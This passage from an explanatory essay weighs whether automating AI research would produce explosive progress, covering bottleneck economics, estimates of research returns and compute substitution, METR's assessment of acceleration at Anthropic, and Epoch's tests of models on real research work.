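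Real laboratories have some ways around such a cap. Better researchers could pick the 12 most promising designs out of a thousand, and more efficient software could fit more experiments onto the same computers. The software may not help if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

The gain from faster thinking depends heavily on how well it can replace other inputs, though moderate speed-ups can hide this. Yudkowsky guesses that thinking a thousand times faster would make progress 50 times faster. If faster thinking can partly make up for scarce computing, and the next thousandfold speed-up brings another factor of 50, then thinking a million times faster makes progress 2,500 times faster. If researchers instead spend 1.9% of every project waiting for computers, and nothing can shorten the wait, a thousandfold speed-up still yields a factor of 50, but a millionfold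 speed-up yields only 53.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and abundance in one can't make up for scarcity in another. Economists call such tasks weak links. Charles Jones's example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the 1986 Challenger accident, in which one faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle.

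Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much such links hold back an economy. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, the value they use, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. The same formula can be applied to research:

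| Share of research costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times the output | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

These gains assume infinitely good AI, yet some are surprisingly small. They also vary so much with σ that anyone unsure about σ should be very unsure about the effect of automating most of AI research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise concludes that the effect depends on the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

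Automation frees people to work on the remaining tasks, an effect that the formula leaves out but Aghion and colleagues include. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and progress can stay exponential without exploding. If automation stops partway, research gets a one-time boost, and long-run growth returns to its old rate.

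Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that is good at improving only one of the two processes needed to train a model. If each process uses half of the compute, even reducing one's share to zero can only double overall efficiency. Progress may then stall unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

Computers are a good precedent for Chollet's side. Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In the summary of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But deciding what to test is a kind of thinking, and the reply to Chollet assumes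 an AI that can do all of a researcher's thinking, which would remove the weak link Jones describes.

Using AI researchers would not remove the physical limits on research. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. Thinking faster does little to shorten either process, although developers can keep improving a model they have already trained.

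More compute would relieve many of these limits, and better AI could help pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable systems bring in more money, which buys more chips. In the simple formula, if every 1% improvement in software leads to e% more compute, growth accelerates when r × (1 + e) exceeds 1. Even with Chollet's r of one half, progress would accelerate if each doubling of software led to more than a doubling of compute, at least until discoveries ran short. This loop would run much more slowly than one that needs only new software, because the chips have to be manufactured.

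Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop of this broader kind for the US economy, in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If machines improve as they have in the economy as a whole, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only if the last weak links disappear. These results are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly past automation happened. In the slower scenario, whether machines eventually perform every task or get stuck on the last 3% makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, although growth eventually explodes in the first case and nearly stagnates in the second.

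## What AI research shows so far

Whether automated AI research would lead to explosive progress depends largely on the returns to research, r, and on how well researchers' thinking can replace the compute needed for experiments. For both, some estimates from the record of human AI research imply explosive progress and others imply a slowdown. Since late 2025, AI has also done enough of the work at leading companies that outsiders can look for an acceleration directly.

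### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured research output by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

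Fitting the full formula to Stockfish's data gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out an r of 1, the threshold for explosive growth. A simpler method, dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests, gives an r of about 2.4. It is less reliable because it works only when both series grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

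For four other fields, the researchers had much less data: only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing papers. They combined these with deliberately vague starting assumptions about r.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
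| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Every median is above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. Logic solvers are not the kind of AI that would improve itself.

Later work mostly builds on Epoch's 2024 estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both studies draw heavily on Epoch's estimates, so neither independently confirms them.

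Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate of r for language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r now run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

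Ho and Whitfill are less confident in their figures. They counted papers on language processing as the research input, but language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. When they counted staff and compute at AI companies, they missed academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would probably raise r. Their output data are no better, because they had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant.

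### Separating researchers from compute

A more serious problem is that compute has grown along with the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022 imply that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Meanwhile, developers' efficiency at training language models improved about 3-fold a year. When two inputs grow steadily together, the data show their combined effect but not how much each contributed.

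The split matters a great deal. Let ε be the weight of compute, meaning the percentage by which effective research input rises when a laboratory has 1% more compute for experiments. Then

growth of software = r × (ε × growth of compute + (1 − ε) × growth of staff)

In an explosion driven by software alone, compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, so r × (1 − ε) must exceed 1. With the OpenAI growth rates (in logarithmic terms, 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff), the answer varies greatly with ε.

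| Weight of compute (ε) | r | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All four rows fit the same data. If compute's weight is above about 16%, the forecast changes from an explosion to a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill guess that the weight is about two thirds, based on compute's share of research budgets. Correcting for this divides all their estimates by three, which leaves every one below 1. The calculation of a tenfold speed-up in 18 months does not include this correction.

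This problem, called multicollinearity, also affects older research on growth. *Estimating Idea Production* reports a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and research effort, as measured by Bloom and colleagues. The 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for telling the parallel-work exponent apart from the difficulty exponent. Erdil and his co-authors could not rule out, from these data alone, that research effort had no effect on productivity.

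### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The correction above assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity, σ, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, a large number of AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

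One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. It estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how companies responded to changing prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the more readily companies switched from people to compute, the higher σ must be.

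This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

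The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, pay stays the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. This is a strong response to the lower price, and σ comes out as 2. Now suppose that the company's largest models have also grown 100-fold. Each full-size experiment then uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ comes out as 0.

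The low estimate is especially doubtful because Whitfill and Wu filled a gap in their data with a single press report. It put the ratio of OpenAI's research compute to its training compute in 2024 at one to three, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes, in effect, that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The high estimate also has weaknesses, since the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the salaries are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources.

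The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones, the first version is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research could improve these methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolation affects whether progress explodes only if AI researchers keep getting better at it as models grow.

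Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would separate the effects of labour and compute, which historical data can't do. But few organisations outside the leading companies could afford to test whether discoveries carry over to the largest models. Newer theory has not settled the matter either, as the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out limits on experimental compute.

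### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's internal data on model performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

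According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is measurement error.

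According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without that assistance, rather than twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

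METR and Anthropic also differed over an earlier assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling within about a year fits poorly with Chollet's argument. He expected more effort only to keep progress steady, but progress sped up noticeably, apparently because AI was doing some of the research. However, this is a single speed-up, and two very different processes could have produced it.

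Suppose writing code takes up half of researchers' time and AI takes over all of it. The researchers can then do twice as much of everything else, and progress doubles. It will not double again when the next model writes code even better, because there is no more coding time to save. Alternatively, each new model might speed up work on its successor by more than the last one did. The two cases look the same after the first doubling. Distinguishing them would take several more generations of models and data on how much of any further acceleration came from extra compute. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This slightly favours the second case in the short run.

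To estimate which case applies, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. If these figures held while staff and compute stayed fixed, ten more points would make research about 2.4 times as productive but roughly 4 times as hard, so progress would slow to about 60% of its starting pace. This result is compatible with what METR observed, because Anthropic's staff and compute have not stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

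The amount of work AI does is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have probably more than doubled what each researcher there can do, but overall progress could have less than doubled because research also needs compute. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

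Most research at Anthropic was also far from automatic. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did only 1% of research and development work on its own, with broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. This share grew very quickly, but r describes what happens when AI does all of the research. The METR result is therefore weak evidence about whether r is above 1.

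### How well AI does research work

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. To test models on more realistic work, Epoch AI gave them its own regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

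A second round followed in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble recognising which findings mattered most and preferred their own output to better work by people.

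These weaknesses matter for the argument about scaling. If AI systems doing research tend to reuse the same ideas, adding more systems will achieve less. And if they can't tell which results are important, people will have to, and human judgement will become the bottleneck.

But the models are improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. That is well above the best result from a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. Hong also found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's work is also not typical of AI research. Many improvements to AI systems are easy to test automatically, so a model with poor judgement might still find some by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work.

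GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, yet they were 17 points apart on the office test, which used Epoch's own work. That gap is a reason for caution about METR's result too. Index scores can rise twice as fast without models becoming useful researchers twice as fast.

### Mathematics and experimental science

Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than it had in 1920. That was reasonable at the time, but it looks out of date after 2026, when AI systems settled several conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. He usually objects to evidence of rapid progress by saying that counts of papers only track the number of people in a field. That objection does not apply here, because mathematicians considered these problems important long before an AI solved them.

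It is less clear whether mathematics will keep advancing at this pace. The stock of famous open problems built up over a long time and resembles the pool of discoveries in Chollet's 2012 simulation. Researchers using a powerful new method could solve the accessible problems in a few years and then progress more slowly. The method could also open up new areas with important problems of their own, in which case the pool would grow as researchers drew on it.

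Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI. Proofs need no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof without a human expert, so developers can run many attempts at once and keep the ones that succeed. This is what the scaling reply to Chollet predicts when researchers become easy to copy. But it also fits Chollet's view that most limits on science lie outside the brain, because mathematics has so few of those limits. Progress in mathematics shows that more thinking can be extremely valuable, but not how much it would help in a field that depends on experiments.

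Skill in mathematics also doesn't automatically make a model better at building AI. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The feedback loop depends on the skills used in AI research, which can improve at a different rate from the ability to prove theorems.

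Experimental science is harder to speed up because experiments take time. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, two of thinking and eight of trials that can't be shortened. Even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce the total to eight years. Better thinking could do more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, so fewer trials are wasted, but each successful drug would still need its eight years of trials. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even AI systems far beyond human ability might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They expect AI in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, costly real-world feedback than AI research does.

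A large acceleration in drug development or materials science would therefore be much stronger evidence against Chollet than the proofs are. If those fields kept their old pace while mathematics and software advanced much faster, he would be right about much of science, but an intelligence explosion could still happen because AI research is done almost entirely on computers.
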